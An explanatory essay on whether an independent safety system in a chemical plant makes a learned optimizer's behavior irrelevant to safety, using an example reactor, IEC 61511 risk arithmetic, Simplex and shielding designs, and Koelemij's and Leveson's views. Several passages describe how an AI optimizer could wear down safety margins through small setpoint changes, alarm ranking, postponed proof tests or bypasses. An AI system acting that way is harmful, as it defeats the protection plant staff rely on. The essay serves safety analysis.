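# Whether an independent safety system makes a learned optimizer's behavior irrelevant to safety

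## How control, shutdown and relief are separated in a process plant

Refineries, chemical works and gas plants hold large amounts of hot, pressurized, flammable or toxic material, and their designers manage it with two sets of equipment. The control system, which engineering standards call the basic process control system, continuously measures temperatures, pressures, levels and flows, and moves valves to keep them where the operators want them. The protective equipment is idle nearly all the time. It consists mainly of shutdown systems, which close valves and stop pumps when a measurement crosses a limit, and relief valves, which let material out before a vessel bursts.

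In the past few years, some companies have given part of the control system's work to learned optimizers, which are programs trained on plant data or in simulation to choose setpoints (target values) or valve positions that improve yield, energy use or throughput. The protective equipment has not changed. Some argue that this equipment, if it is independent, limits all the harm the optimizer can do, so nobody needs to examine the optimizer's behavior for safety. Others reply that protective equipment sometimes fails, covers only some hazards, and has to act more or less often depending on how the optimizer runs the plant. Much of the dispute depends on which device measures what and which device moves what, and a single vessel is enough to show this.

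### One reactor, from the control loops to the flare

A stirred steel reactor serves as an example here, with invented but ordinary numbers. Liquid feed flows in continuously and reacts almost as fast as it arrives, giving off heat, and product flows out at the bottom. Cooling water in a jacket around the vessel removes the heat. The contents are volatile, so the pressure rises and falls with the temperature. The reactor normally operates at 90 °C and 10 bar, and its design pressure is 16 bar.

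Suppose the cooling-water pump stops and nothing responds. Feed keeps arriving, the heat stays in the vessel, and the pressure climbs, a little faster as the contents get hotter. It passes 12 bar after about 12 minutes, 14 bar after 23 and 16 bar after 32. After about 80 minutes, at roughly twice the design pressure, a joint or weld fails and flammable liquid flashes into a cloud of vapor. Those 80 minutes are the process safety time, the time between a dangerous deviation and the harm if nothing intervenes. A protective action that takes longer cannot prevent the harm. Eighty minutes is relatively long; in some other reactors the process safety time is a few minutes or less.

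The lowest layer is a few control loops. One measures the reactor temperature and moves the cooling-water valve, another measures the feed flow and moves the feed control valve, and a third holds the liquid level by moving the outlet valve. Each has a setpoint, and nearly all such loops use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, a method from the 1920s that calculates the valve movement from the current gap between measurement and setpoint, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. A loop cannot hold its setpoint if its sensor drifts, its valve sticks, or equipment it depends on fails. For example, if the cooling-water pump stops, the temperature loop opens the cooling valve fully but no water flows through it.

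The learned optimizer works above the control loops. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) separates regulatory control, which keeps variables at their setpoints, from setpoint scheduling, which adjusts the setpoints to meet economic aims. The example reactor's optimizer does the scheduling. Every few minutes it reads the temperatures, the flows and the latest product analysis, then writes the setpoints for temperature and feed flow.

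Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a program that acts on a plant directly. The program tries actions, mostly on a simulator, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns the plant's current state into an action) to minimize some quantity summed over time. For the reactor, that quantity might be energy used per tonne plus a penalty for product outside its specification. Engineers can add temperature or pressure limits to the training problem, but Bloor and colleagues caution that a common way of doing this satisfies the limits only on average, which is typically too weak for engineering systems. The optimizer can also choose badly because of a false sensor reading, a plant condition missing from its training, or a simulator that differs from the real vessel. Control engineers therefore limit the values it can send to the control system, which here accepts only temperature setpoints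 between 85 and 95 °C.

At 12 bar an alarm sounds in the control room. The operator has about 11 minutes before the next layer acts, which is enough time to look at the trends, see that the cooling flow is zero, and close the feed valve from the console. Several ordinary problems can prevent this. The alarm may depend on the same faulty transmitter that gave a control loop a false reading, it may arrive among two hundred others, or the operator may be busy with a different unit.

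The safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the plant to a safe state when the plant crosses a limit. In the example reactor, it has three pressure transmitters, separate from the one the control system uses, and a dedicated logic unit. When any two of the three read above 14 bar, the logic unit closes a shutoff valve in the feed line, upstream of the feed control valve. Since the feed is the source of the heat, the pressure then levels off. Engineers call a protective action like this a safety function, and its operation a trip. A trip usually shuts down part of the plant and can stop production for a day.

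A spring closes the shutoff valve when the air supply fails, so a power cut or a broken air line shuts the reactor down instead of leaving it unprotected. Hidden failures are more worrying. A valve that has stood open for three years may have seized, and nobody finds out until it has to close or a technician runs a proof test, a periodic test for such failures. Sticky material can plug the connections of all three transmitters at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts. Staff can also deliberately disable a safety function for testing, repair or convenience, which is called a bypass. If they forget to remove it, the reactor has no trip.

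The relief valve has no electronics, so no program can command it to stay closed. A spring holds a disc against an opening at the top of the vessel until the pressure beneath the disc reaches 16 bar and overcomes the spring. Some vessels instead have a relief device called a bursting disc, a thin metal membrane that tears at a set pressure. But polymer can plug the valve's inlet, corrosion can hold its disc to the seat, and a maintenance crew can leave the isolation valve beneath it closed. Even if the relief valve opens fully, it may be too small if vapor forms faster than the designer assumed.

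The relief valve discharges through a pipe to the flare, a tall stack with a pilot flame that burns the vapor at a distance from people. The flare does not measure or move anything. It fails if the pilot goes out, liquid collects in the pipe, or so many vessels discharge at once that the pipe cannot carry the flow.

### Demands, failure probabilities and one multiplication

A protection layer is any safeguard that engineers count separately when they estimate risk. The three in the example are the operator's response to the alarm, the trip, and the relief valve with its flare. A demand is an event in which a protection layer has to act, and the demand rate is the number of demands per year. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the layer does not act in a demand.

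For safety instrumented systems, the standard IEC 61511 sorts required reliability into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions that face a demand no more than about once a year, the bands are these:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | In words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | between once in 100 and once in 1,000 |
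| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 |

A safety integrity level applies to a whole safety function, from sensor through logic to valve. A poor valve therefore limits the level the function can reach, even if the logic unit is excellent.

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is the risk estimate that strings these numbers together. It takes how often a cause occurs and multiplies by the failure probability of each independent layer that would have to fail before harm follows. Say the reactor's cooling pump stops once in ten years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, the trip is a SIL 2 function with a failure probability of 0.005, and the relief valve fails one time in a hundred:

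0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.0000005 per year

That is one burst vessel in two million years from this cause. The same calculation shows that the trip faces a demand once in a hundred years (0.1 × 0.1) and the relief valve once in twenty thousand. A full analysis repeats the calculation for other causes, such as a feed valve stuck open, and justifies the failure probabilities with formulas and field data.

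The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If whatever defeats the trip always defeats the relief valve too, as with polymer thick enough to plug both, the last factor drops out and the result becomes one burst in twenty thousand years. The optimizer is not counted as a protection layer because it protects nothing, but it can still affect the result by changing the first number, the frequency of causes.

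### What learned optimizers write in plants today

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, sorts AI for plants by what the program is allowed to do: only propose setpoints to an operator, enter setpoints into loops that already run automatically, or set the manipulated variable, which in practice means how far a valve is open.

Evonik Oxeno's COMPAS, in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, shows operators an efficient operating point on a dashboard, and the operators make the final decision. To build it, engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models on the results. Evonik reported in November 2026 that steam use per unit of product fell by around six percent in the first applications.

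Yokogawa installed an optimizer at Oman LNG, a producer of liquefied natural gas. Every 15 minutes, it computes new setpoints and passes them to the plant's advanced process control (APC) software. The APC software predicts the plant's response with a mathematical model and sends setpoints to the PID loops. This optimizer uses an engineering model rather than a learned policy, but it occupies the same place in the hierarchy as the one on the example reactor.

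The best-documented learned optimizer goes further and moves valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was the elastomers business of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. PID and APC had never held the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, partly because rain and snow disturbed the column, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. That interval comes from a conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, reported in Control Global's Yokogawa-sponsored article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

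Yokogawa trained the program on a simulator of the column, using FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), a reinforcement-learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Engineers compared the program's choices with past and live plant data. For about six months afterward, the program displayed valve positions and operators typed in the ones they accepted. The program then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced the formal adoption in March 2023, after nearly a year of running, and reported a 40% reduction in the steam used to hold the liquid level. According to Sakura, the program has now been in routine use for more than four years without a model-related problem.

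The optimizer at Yokkaichi may set the openings of two control valves, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active throughout. Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* said they had not worried about handing over control, because the plant has safety instrumentation and they can stop the AI and return to normal operation. They also recalled that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could switch the program off, because it was moving the valves in ways the operators had not thought of. These accounts describe no trips or near misses, but they also don't give the number of alarms or trips before and after the change, which a safety engineer would ask for first.

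In the example reactor, an optimizer that writes setpoints leaves the temperature loop in control of the cooling valve. If it chooses a bad setpoint, say 95 °C when the catalyst is fresh and 88 °C would be wise, the loop still measures the temperature every second and moves the valve to hold 95 °C. The reactor stays under control at the wrong temperature, and the clamp keeps the setpoint from getting any worse. If the optimizer writes the valve position directly, no temperature loop adjusts the valve. A program that freezes with the valve 20% open leaves it there while the reactor heats up, until an output limit, an operator or the trip intervenes. At Yokkaichi, giving the program direct control of the valves was a smaller change than it sounds, because people had been moving them by hand and no automatic loop was removed.

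Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia is a larger case with fewer published details. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated FKDPP agents directly control the plant's acid gas removal unit, where an amine solution washes hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. The companies introduced the agents in three phases. In initial results, the unit used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, but a detailed evaluation is still under way. The announcement does not name the variables that the agents write. "Directly control" suggests valve positions, but some of the variables may be setpoints.

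Such projects have so far needed custom engineering, but CENTUM R7.02, the latest version of Yokogawa's main control system, includes AI functions as standard. It has been on sale since 19 November 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the optimizer is a block inside the field control station, the same controller that executes the ordinary loops, and that operators watch it from their usual screens as they would a PID loop. This source is a machine-written news summary, so the claim deserves some caution. If it is right, a plant with R7.02 could use a learned policy to control a valve without adding separate hardware.

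Honeywell is targeting a different layer, the operator. Its Experion Cognition platform, demonstrated as a proof of concept at Borouge International's Ruwais site in Abu Dhabi, makes recommendations and automated decisions, and acts on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). On the example reactor, software would then respond to the alarm, where the risk estimate had assumed a person would. The factor of 0.1 for the operator would need a new justification before anyone applied it to software.

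The accounts of Yokkaichi and Fadhili describe no path by which an optimizer could write to the safety system, but they do not expressly rule one out. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the safety and interlock functions remain fully intact, which means that they still work but leaves open who can send them commands. The word "interlock" is also ambiguous, because in the 2022 account Yokogawa describes CENTUM as having interlocking functions of its own and working with separate emergency shutdown equipment. CENTUM's own interlocks are software in the control system that also receives the optimizer's commands, so a fault in that system could disable both the interlocks and the control functions.

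A data link usually joins the control and safety systems so that operators can see the state of the trips on their normal screens. Nearly all the traffic runs from the safety system to the control system. Where commands can travel the other way, they are typically requests to reset a trip or set a bypass, and careful plants put them behind a key switch. IEC 61511 has rules on this separation, but checking whether a site follows them requires inspecting its wiring and configuration. In the example reactor, the separation is strict. The optimizer writes clamped setpoints for temperature and feed flow, and has no path to the trip logic, the shutoff valve or the bypass.

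## The case that independent protection makes the optimizer's behavior irrelevant

The example reactor's trip closes the same valve when the pressure passes 14 bar, whatever the cause. The cooling pump may have stopped, an operator may have typed 50 instead of 5, or a neural network may have output a feed rate that was far too high. People who think the optimizer's behavior is irrelevant to safety see a bad network output as one more cause of high pressure, like a stuck valve. Engineers don't need to know why a valve stuck to trust the trip.

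Proponents also argue that designers already expect faulty control when they choose the protection. In the guidance published with its standard IEC 61511, IEC (2003) describes control-system failure, whether in a sensor, a valve or the controller, as an important cause of demands on the safety system. It also lists manual interventions and maintenance errors. So when a designer decided that the reactor needed a SIL 2 trip and a relief valve, the calculation already allowed for a control system that sometimes drives the plant to its limits, and for people whose decisions nobody has verified mathematically. On this view, an optimizer that occasionally makes a bad move adds no new kind of event.

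### From one policy to every policy

Let S be the set of safe states of the plant, which for the reactor are all states with the pressure below 16 bar. Let R be the set of states from which the trip can still keep the plant in S. The trip closes only the feed valve, and the optimizer keeps sending setpoints afterward, so R must allow for the worst the optimizer could then do. A state belongs to R if, once the feed valve closes, the pressure stays below 16 bar even with no cooling and regardless of what commands the control system sends afterward.

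Suppose the plant starts in R. The claim is that if the trip always fires before the plant leaves R, the plant stays in S under every control policy.

The proof has two cases. If the trip never fires, the plant never leaves R, which lies within S. If the trip fires, the plant is still in R at that moment, and by the definition of R it remains in S from then on.

In this argument, the optimizer's behavior is irrelevant because the proof covers every policy. It assumes nothing about the policy, so it applies equally to a well-trained network, an untrained one, one that outputs random numbers, and one that a saboteur trained to burst the vessel. If the conclusion holds for all of them, finding out which one is running cannot change it. If the proof showed only that the plant stays safe under one particular policy, engineers would have to inspect the network, and inspect it again after each retraining.

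Engineers still have to show that the trip fires early enough, but they can do that from the hardware. If cooling fails at the normal feed rate, the reactor pressure takes nine minutes to rise from 14 to 16 bar. A policy could make this worse by opening the feed control valve fully. Suppose the pressure then rises six times as fast, covering the same range in 90 seconds. If the transmitters, logic unit and shutoff valve need 20 seconds in total, the trip still acts in time. The 90 seconds depends on the sizes of the valve and the feed pump, and no network can feed the reactor faster than they allow.

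Pressure is only part of the plant's state, though. Suppose one reactor is at 14 bar and all its feed has reacted. A second reactor is also at 14 bar, but it ran too cold for an hour, so unreacted feed built up. That feed keeps reacting after the shutoff valve closes and raises the pressure past 16 bar. Only the first reactor is in R, although both pressure transmitters read 14 bar. A trip at 14 bar therefore meets the requirement only if no policy can bring the plant to that pressure with too much unreacted feed inside. Engineers would have to prove that, or add a second trip that stops the feed when the reactor gets too cold.

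### What has to be true of the plant

The proof is sound, but it applies to a real plant only under five conditions:

- The measurement is true. Three transmitters with plugged connections can all show 11 bar while the vessel is at 15.
- The trip acts. A forgotten bypass or a seized shutoff valve is enough to break this condition.
- It acts in time. This depends on the speed of the equipment and also, as the unreacted feed shows, on the choice of what to measure.
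- S covers all the harm. Here S means a pressure below 16 bar, and a policy that slowly corrodes the vessel can stay inside S until the wall is too thin to hold even 10 bar.
- The optimizer cannot alter the trip. If it could raise the 14 bar limit or set a bypass, "every policy" would include policies that switch the trip off.

### Simplex and shielding

Computer scientists applied the same reasoning in the 1990s, when Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers try new control software on a running machine. It pairs a complicated, high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple, fully verified one. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves R, the region from which that controller can recover. The simple controller takes the place of the trip.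 The machine keeps running after the switch, so a false alarm costs much less than a day of lost production.

Current guidance on AI includes designs similar to Simplex. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) summarizes the draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on using AI in and around safety systems. In one of the draft's design patterns, a backup that uses no AI takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. The backup may perform worse than the AI, or do nothing if that is safe. In another, a supervisor restricts the AI to a safe subset of actions. The limits of 85 and 95 °C on the example reactor's temperature setpoint are a crude supervisor of this kind.

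Shielding applies the idea to reinforcement learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a "shield" in advance from a rule about what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. The rule can be a minimum water level in a tank, or it can involve time, such as requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes a move, the system responds, and the system loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The states from which the system can always avoid losing form the winning region, which corresponds to R. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to start braking long before it reaches the edge.

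A shield can give the learning program a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the program choose and replace the action only if it is unsafe. Either way, the program keeps learning, and the protection covers training as well as later use. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the guarantee as largely independent of the learning algorithm, because shielding requires only mild assumptions about the program's inputs and outputs. But the guarantee depends on the model, which has to include everything the real environment can do. If a real reactor can heat up faster than the model permits, the shield intervenes too late. A pressure trip has the same weakness, because its 14 bar limit also comes from a model of the reactor. However, process plants put the trip in separate hardware, whereas a shield that runs on the same computer as the learning program can fail along with it.

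### What IEC 61511 requires

The text of the first edition of IEC 61511 is public because India adopted it unchanged, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009). The second edition dates from 2016. Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis and a contributor since 1994 to ISA 84, a committee that works on the standard, reads it out clause by clause in a podcast. The rules that matter here changed little between the editions:

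| Rule | 2003 edition | 2016 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of control and safety systems | Separate and independent, to the extent that the safety system's integrity does not suffer (11.2.4) | Same substance (11.2.4) |
| Lowest failure rate an analyst may assume for an ordinary control system | 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour (8.2.2) | Same (8.2.2) |
| Most credit for an ordinary control system as a protection layer | Risk reduction below 10 (9.4.2) | Risk reduction of 10 or less (9.3.2) |
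| Control-system layers that count in one accident sequence | No fixed number | One if the control system caused the event, otherwise two (9.3.4) |

The separation rule is looser than it sounds. In the Kenexis episode on this clause, Marszal says that the committee starts backpedaling within the sentence, with the words "to the extent". The notes to the clause allow the two systems to exchange data and even share devices, provided that a control failure cannot disable a safety function. IEC illustrates the risk of sharing with a level sensor used by both a control loop and a high-level trip. If the sensor fails low, the controller lets more liquid into the vessel and the trip does not detect the high level. According to the guidance, it is difficult to make such an arrangement acceptable even for a SIL 1 function.

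Plants also differ in how separate their control and safety systems are. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes a range of designs. At one end, the two systems have no connection. In the middle, they have separate logic units but share a network, and sometimes the workstation on which engineers program both. At the other end, a single logic unit does both jobs. The association found the shared-network designs increasingly common in 2017 and the single-unit designs still rare. A plant with no connection between the systems almost automatically meets the fifth condition, that the optimizer cannot alter the trip, while a plant with a shared workstation relies on passwords and access rights to meet it.

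The failure-rate floor is the part of the standard closest to the bounding argument. An analyst may not assume that an ordinary control system has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour for a given hazard, because the range just below that belongs to SIL 1. This limit is about one failure in 11 years, which most companies round to one in ten. Anyone who claims a lower rate has to design, test and maintain the controller as a safety-rated one.

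In the Kenexis episode about the failure-rate floor, Marszal calls the floor very pessimistic for hardware, since it would mean ten failures a year at a small plant with 100 control loops. He accepts it anyway, partly because staff can usually change a control loop without the formal review that a change to the safety system needs.

The rule supports the view that the optimizer is irrelevant, because every risk estimate that follows the rule already assumes the controller fails dangerously about once a decade. But the rule limits only how low a failure rate an analyst may assume, and a real control system can fail more often. If an optimizer pushed the reactor to its pressure limit every month, an estimate based on 0.1 failures a year would be too low by a factor of 120.

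It would also take about 34 years without a failure to show from experience that an optimizer is as good as the floor of 0.09 dangerous failures a year. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on a device's yearly rate of dangerous failures, with 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of years it has run without one. The optimizer at Yokkaichi has run for a little over four years without a model-related problem, which by itself supports a limit of about 0.7 a year.

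The cap on credit limits how much the estimate can rely on the control system for protection. In the Kenexis episode on the cap, Marszal gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and can burst. The control system may respond by turning the burner down to a minimum flame, and a separate alarm may prompt the operator to act. The analyst can count both responses, at a factor of ten each, if a failed pump stopped the flow, but only one of them if the control loop for the flow failed.

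Suppose the optimizer causes the overheating in the example reactor. The analyst may credit only one protection that relies on the control system. The operator's response to the alarm is that one, since the alarm appears on the control system's screens, so the limits on the temperature setpoint get no credit. If the optimizer fails dangerously once in ten years, the calculation is the same as for the cooling pump and again gives one burst vessel in two million years. Nearly all the protection comes from equipment the optimizer cannot touch. This is good evidence for the argument, as long as the estimate of one dangerous failure in ten years is right.

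### What operators gain from the argument

If the argument holds, nobody has to verify a neural network. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India also adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), warns that a machine-learned function's behavior is hard to explain and its performance is hard to guarantee. Exhaustive testing is impractical. If the reactor's optimizer reads 20 measurements and engineers divide each into ten bands, there are 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about three million years to test at a million per second. Mathematical verification can cover many inputs at once, but it requires trustworthy models of both the plant and the network. By contrast, technicians routinely test pressure trips.

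Operators can also experiment more freely with the optimizer. The technical report notes that continuous updating undermines earlier verification because the program drifts from the version engineers tested. With an independent trip in place, a team can retrain the optimizer every week or give it a new objective without reopening the safety case. The 61508 Association's reasons for separating the control system from the safety system include the freedom to change the control system and the smaller amount of analysis required. In the Kenexis episode on separation, Marszal says that if one system did both jobs, staff would need formal approval for every setpoint change, and the plant would be practically impossible to run.

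IEC gives the same reason for separation, but adds a note that uncontrolled changes to the control system can increase the demands on the safety system. Retraining an optimizer every week without review would be such a change.

### The strong claim and the modest one

People in this debate tend to conflate two claims. The strong claim is that the optimizer's behavior is irrelevant to safety. The modest claim is that independent protection limits the harm to a known level. The proof supports the strong claim only if all five of its conditions hold without exception, and at least one always has exceptions. The reactor's trip fails to act in one demand out of 200, so the expected number of failures depends on the number of demands, which the optimizer influences. The modest claim can still hold, because even under constant demands the trip cannot fail to protect the plant more often than it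 breaks down.

The claim that independent protection makes an optimizer's behavior irrelevant to safety is seldom stated outright in print. Imubit, which sells an optimizer based on reinforcement learning, comes close on a marketing page that says the safety system keeps final authority over safety decisions, "ensuring profitability improvements never compromise protection." But the same page promises that the optimizer will reduce unnecessary shutdowns by keeping the plant away from its trip limits. An optimizer that can reduce the number of trips can presumably also increase it by behaving badly, so its behavior does matter to safety.

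A more careful version of the argument comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, which classifies uses of AI by their effect on safety functions. At the lowest level, D, the AI is not part of a safety function and does not affect one because of "sufficient segregation and behavior control", as Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) put it in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. They place their own system at this level. It predicts how leaked hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels, and a conventional emergency shutdown acts independently if the gas reaches a flammable concentration. They argue that faults in the components that check the AI's inputs and monitor its operation could cause unnecessary actions but could not compromise safety.

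Flehmig and colleagues' hydrogen system is an easier case than the reactor because it only informs operators, who decide what to do. An optimizer controls the plant directly and can create the conditions that the shutdown has to respond to. Level D, by definition, requires control of the AI's behavior as well as segregation. Flehmig and colleagues included input checks, monitoring and a human supervisor who can override the output, and did not treat the emergency shutdown as a reason to leave the AI unexamined.

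The clearest modest version of this case comes from an operator, ENEOS Materials. Control Global reported that the company's Sakura said of the optimizer at Yokkaichi that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." On this account the model is one of several barriers, so its behavior still matters to safety. At ENEOS, engineers accordingly checked the optimizer's control actions for safety before it controlled any valves, and they sent it back for more training when they found its behavior hard to explain.

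## The case that the optimizer remains part of the hazard

Many process safety engineers agree that the example reactor's trip would close the feed valve no matter what the optimizer did, but they still want the risk estimate to include a number for the optimizer. They set a limit on total risk and divide it among the possible causes. Suppose the reactor's owner will tolerate one burst vessel in a million years. The trip fails in one demand out of 200 and the relief valve in one out of 100, so together they let through one demand in 20,000. To stay within the limit, the trip can face no more than one demand every 50 years. The cooling pump stops once in ten years and the operator fails to correct it one time in ten, which takes up half of that allowance. If the optimizer drives the pressure up once in ten years, roughly the lowest rate IEC 61511 lets an analyst assume, and the operator again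 misses one time in ten, it takes up the other half and leaves no room for other causes, such as a feed valve that sticks open.

On this view, independent protection makes the optimizer's behavior matter 20,000 times less, but somebody still has to know the demand rate to which that reduction applies. IEC 61511 requires designers to record the demand rate they assume for each safety function, and requires the plant to compare it with the real rate once the function is in service. The assumed rate for the trip is one demand in 50 years, which is too rare to check by counting. The 12 bar alarm should sound ten times as often, about once in five years, so if it sounds four times in the optimizer's first year, the assumed rate was almost certainly wrong. Limits on the setpoints help keep the rate down. Retraining produces a different policy, so the count has to start again.

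The owner would probably switch off an optimizer that tripped the reactor every month, because each trip stops production for a day and a year of monthly trips would lose about 3% of output. Proponents of the bounding argument can therefore answer that commercial pressure enforces the budget. But an optimizer that causes one demand every five years exceeds the budget tenfold while losing almost no production, so the owner would have little commercial reason to switch it off.

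### Koelemij on authority

In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (June 2026), Sinclair Koelemij, a risk consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, proposes a way to decide which programs deserve the closest attention. He separates capability, meaning how well a program predicts or optimizes, from authority, meaning what it may change in the real world. In his view, understanding a reactor does not necessarily make a program dangerous, but being able to influence it may. He recommends that owners establish what the AI can change, under which conditions, and how short the path is from its decision to a physical consequence. By that measure, a crude program that writes the example reactor's feed setpoint needs more scrutiny than a highly capable one that only displays advice.

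Authority in Koelemij's sense includes setpoints, alarm priorities, maintenance timing, and the order of steps in a startup. Some of these affect the protection layers without any command to the safety system. In the example reactor, a program that ranks alarms could move the 12 bar alarm down the operator's list, and a program that schedules maintenance could postpone the shutoff valve's proof test, so a seized valve would go undetected for longer. Koelemij's rule is that AI and optimization systems must not be able to modify shutdown logic, change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards.

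He also warns of small changes that each look plausible but together reduce the margin to hazardous operation. Suppose that in the reactor, unreacted feed raises the pressure by another 0.4 bar after a trip if the reactor was running at 90 °C, and by 0.4 bar more for each degree below that. The trip acts at 14 bar and the vessel's limit is 16 bar, which leaves a margin of 2 bar. An optimizer lowers the setpoint by one degree a week. No operator would object to a single degree, and every value is inside the permitted range of 85 to 95 °C. At 86 °C, the pressure rise after a trip would use up the whole margin. At 85 °C, the pressure would reach 16.4 bar even if the trip worked perfectly, unless the relief valve opened first.

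Koelemij attributes this pattern to a compromised or manipulated AI. An optimizer nobody had tampered with would behave the same way if cooler operation produced less by-product and its objective rewarded the reduction.

Much of Koelemij's essay supports the bounding argument. He writes that who or what started an accident is rarely the most important question, because a runaway reaction can follow the same course whether an operator, a software defect or an AI started it. He describes process safety as assuming that every actor will eventually be wrong. Yet he also wants the AI's authority to be "bounded, monitored, validated, and overridable", and there would be little reason to monitor or validate an AI whose behavior could not affect safety. He argues from engineering principles and gives no incident data, so the essay is more useful as a statement of the position than as evidence for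 it.

A defender of the bounding argument would say that the trip responds to the state of the reactor, and five small steps to 85 °C end in the same state as one large step. If that state is unsafe, the designers chose the wrong limits and should add a low-temperature trip or raise the 85 °C limit, neither of which involves studying the optimizer. Official guidance also covers this arrangement, since the scope of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes using conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe.

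This is a good answer for a hazard somebody has identified. But a reactor under manual control might spend thirty years close to 90 °C, and nobody would discover that the 85 °C limit was wrong.

### Leveson on accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects the model of accidents behind the arithmetic. Conventional risk estimates treat an accident as a chain of failures, so each added layer is one more thing that has to fail. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at a batch reactor in England in which nothing failed. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the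 computer did as programmed. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the cooling water had only begun to increase, so the computer held the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

The relief valve prevented the vessel from bursting, but it did so by releasing chemicals. If harm includes that release, the harm occurred even though every component worked as designed, and more reliable components would not have prevented it.

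Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Analysts list the constraints that the plant must never violate, such as having enough cooling for the catalyst present, and identify the people and machines that enforce each one. An accident means that this enforcement was inadequate, whether or not anything broke. Safety in this model is a property of the whole plant, so an engineer can measure a valve's reliability in isolation but not its safety.

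Adding a layer may therefore not help, because the new layer interacts with the others. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) gives the example of an Air Force system with two relief valves, the second of which an operator was supposed to open if the first did not open. The operator commanded the first valve to open, and the panel lights showed it open. But the lights were wired to detect power at the valve, and the valve had not moved. Because of the false reading, the operator left the second valve closed, and the system exploded. An extensive risk assessment had correctly found that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but it did not cover the wiring of the lights.

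A protective device can add to the danger by working as intended. At Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands in 2014, an automatic system shut off the path to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which trapped gas from a reaction that nobody had thought possible. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, emphasizes that the protection devices worked as designed and lists overreliance on protection systems among the systemic causes of accidents.

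*A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) makes the clearest connection to optimizers. It points out that optimization software can vary hundreds of setpoints at once, while engineers usually set safety limits for one unit at a time. Ten copies of the example reactor might share one flare. Operators happen to run two or three of them close to their pressure limits at any moment, and the flare can handle that many relief valves opening together. An optimizer then runs all ten near the limit because they earn more there. Each reactor still has its own trip and a relief valve of the right size, but a power cut that stops every cooling pump could now send more gas to the flare than the pipe can carry. No single reactor's pressure transmitter would show the problem in advance.

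Leveson and Stephanopoulos also argue, contrary to a common claim, that software which only advises operators can be safety-critical, since bad advice can cause an accident too. Koelemij puts more weight on the human who makes the final decision, although he agrees that advice can influence what people do.

A little evidence suggests that ordinary hazard reviews miss interactions of this kind. Leveson's 2026 paper describes a comparison at a fertilizer plant by Jamal and colleagues. A team of experts had carried out a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which specialists go through a design and ask what would follow from deviations such as "no flow". They produced 436 actions but did not notice that a gas supply valve needed to close whenever one particular reactor tripped, an omission that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, less than half the size and unaware of the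 fire, analyzed the same design with a method based on STAMP and found the problem in less than half the time. This is only one plant, and the account comes from Leveson, who invented the second team's method. She says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

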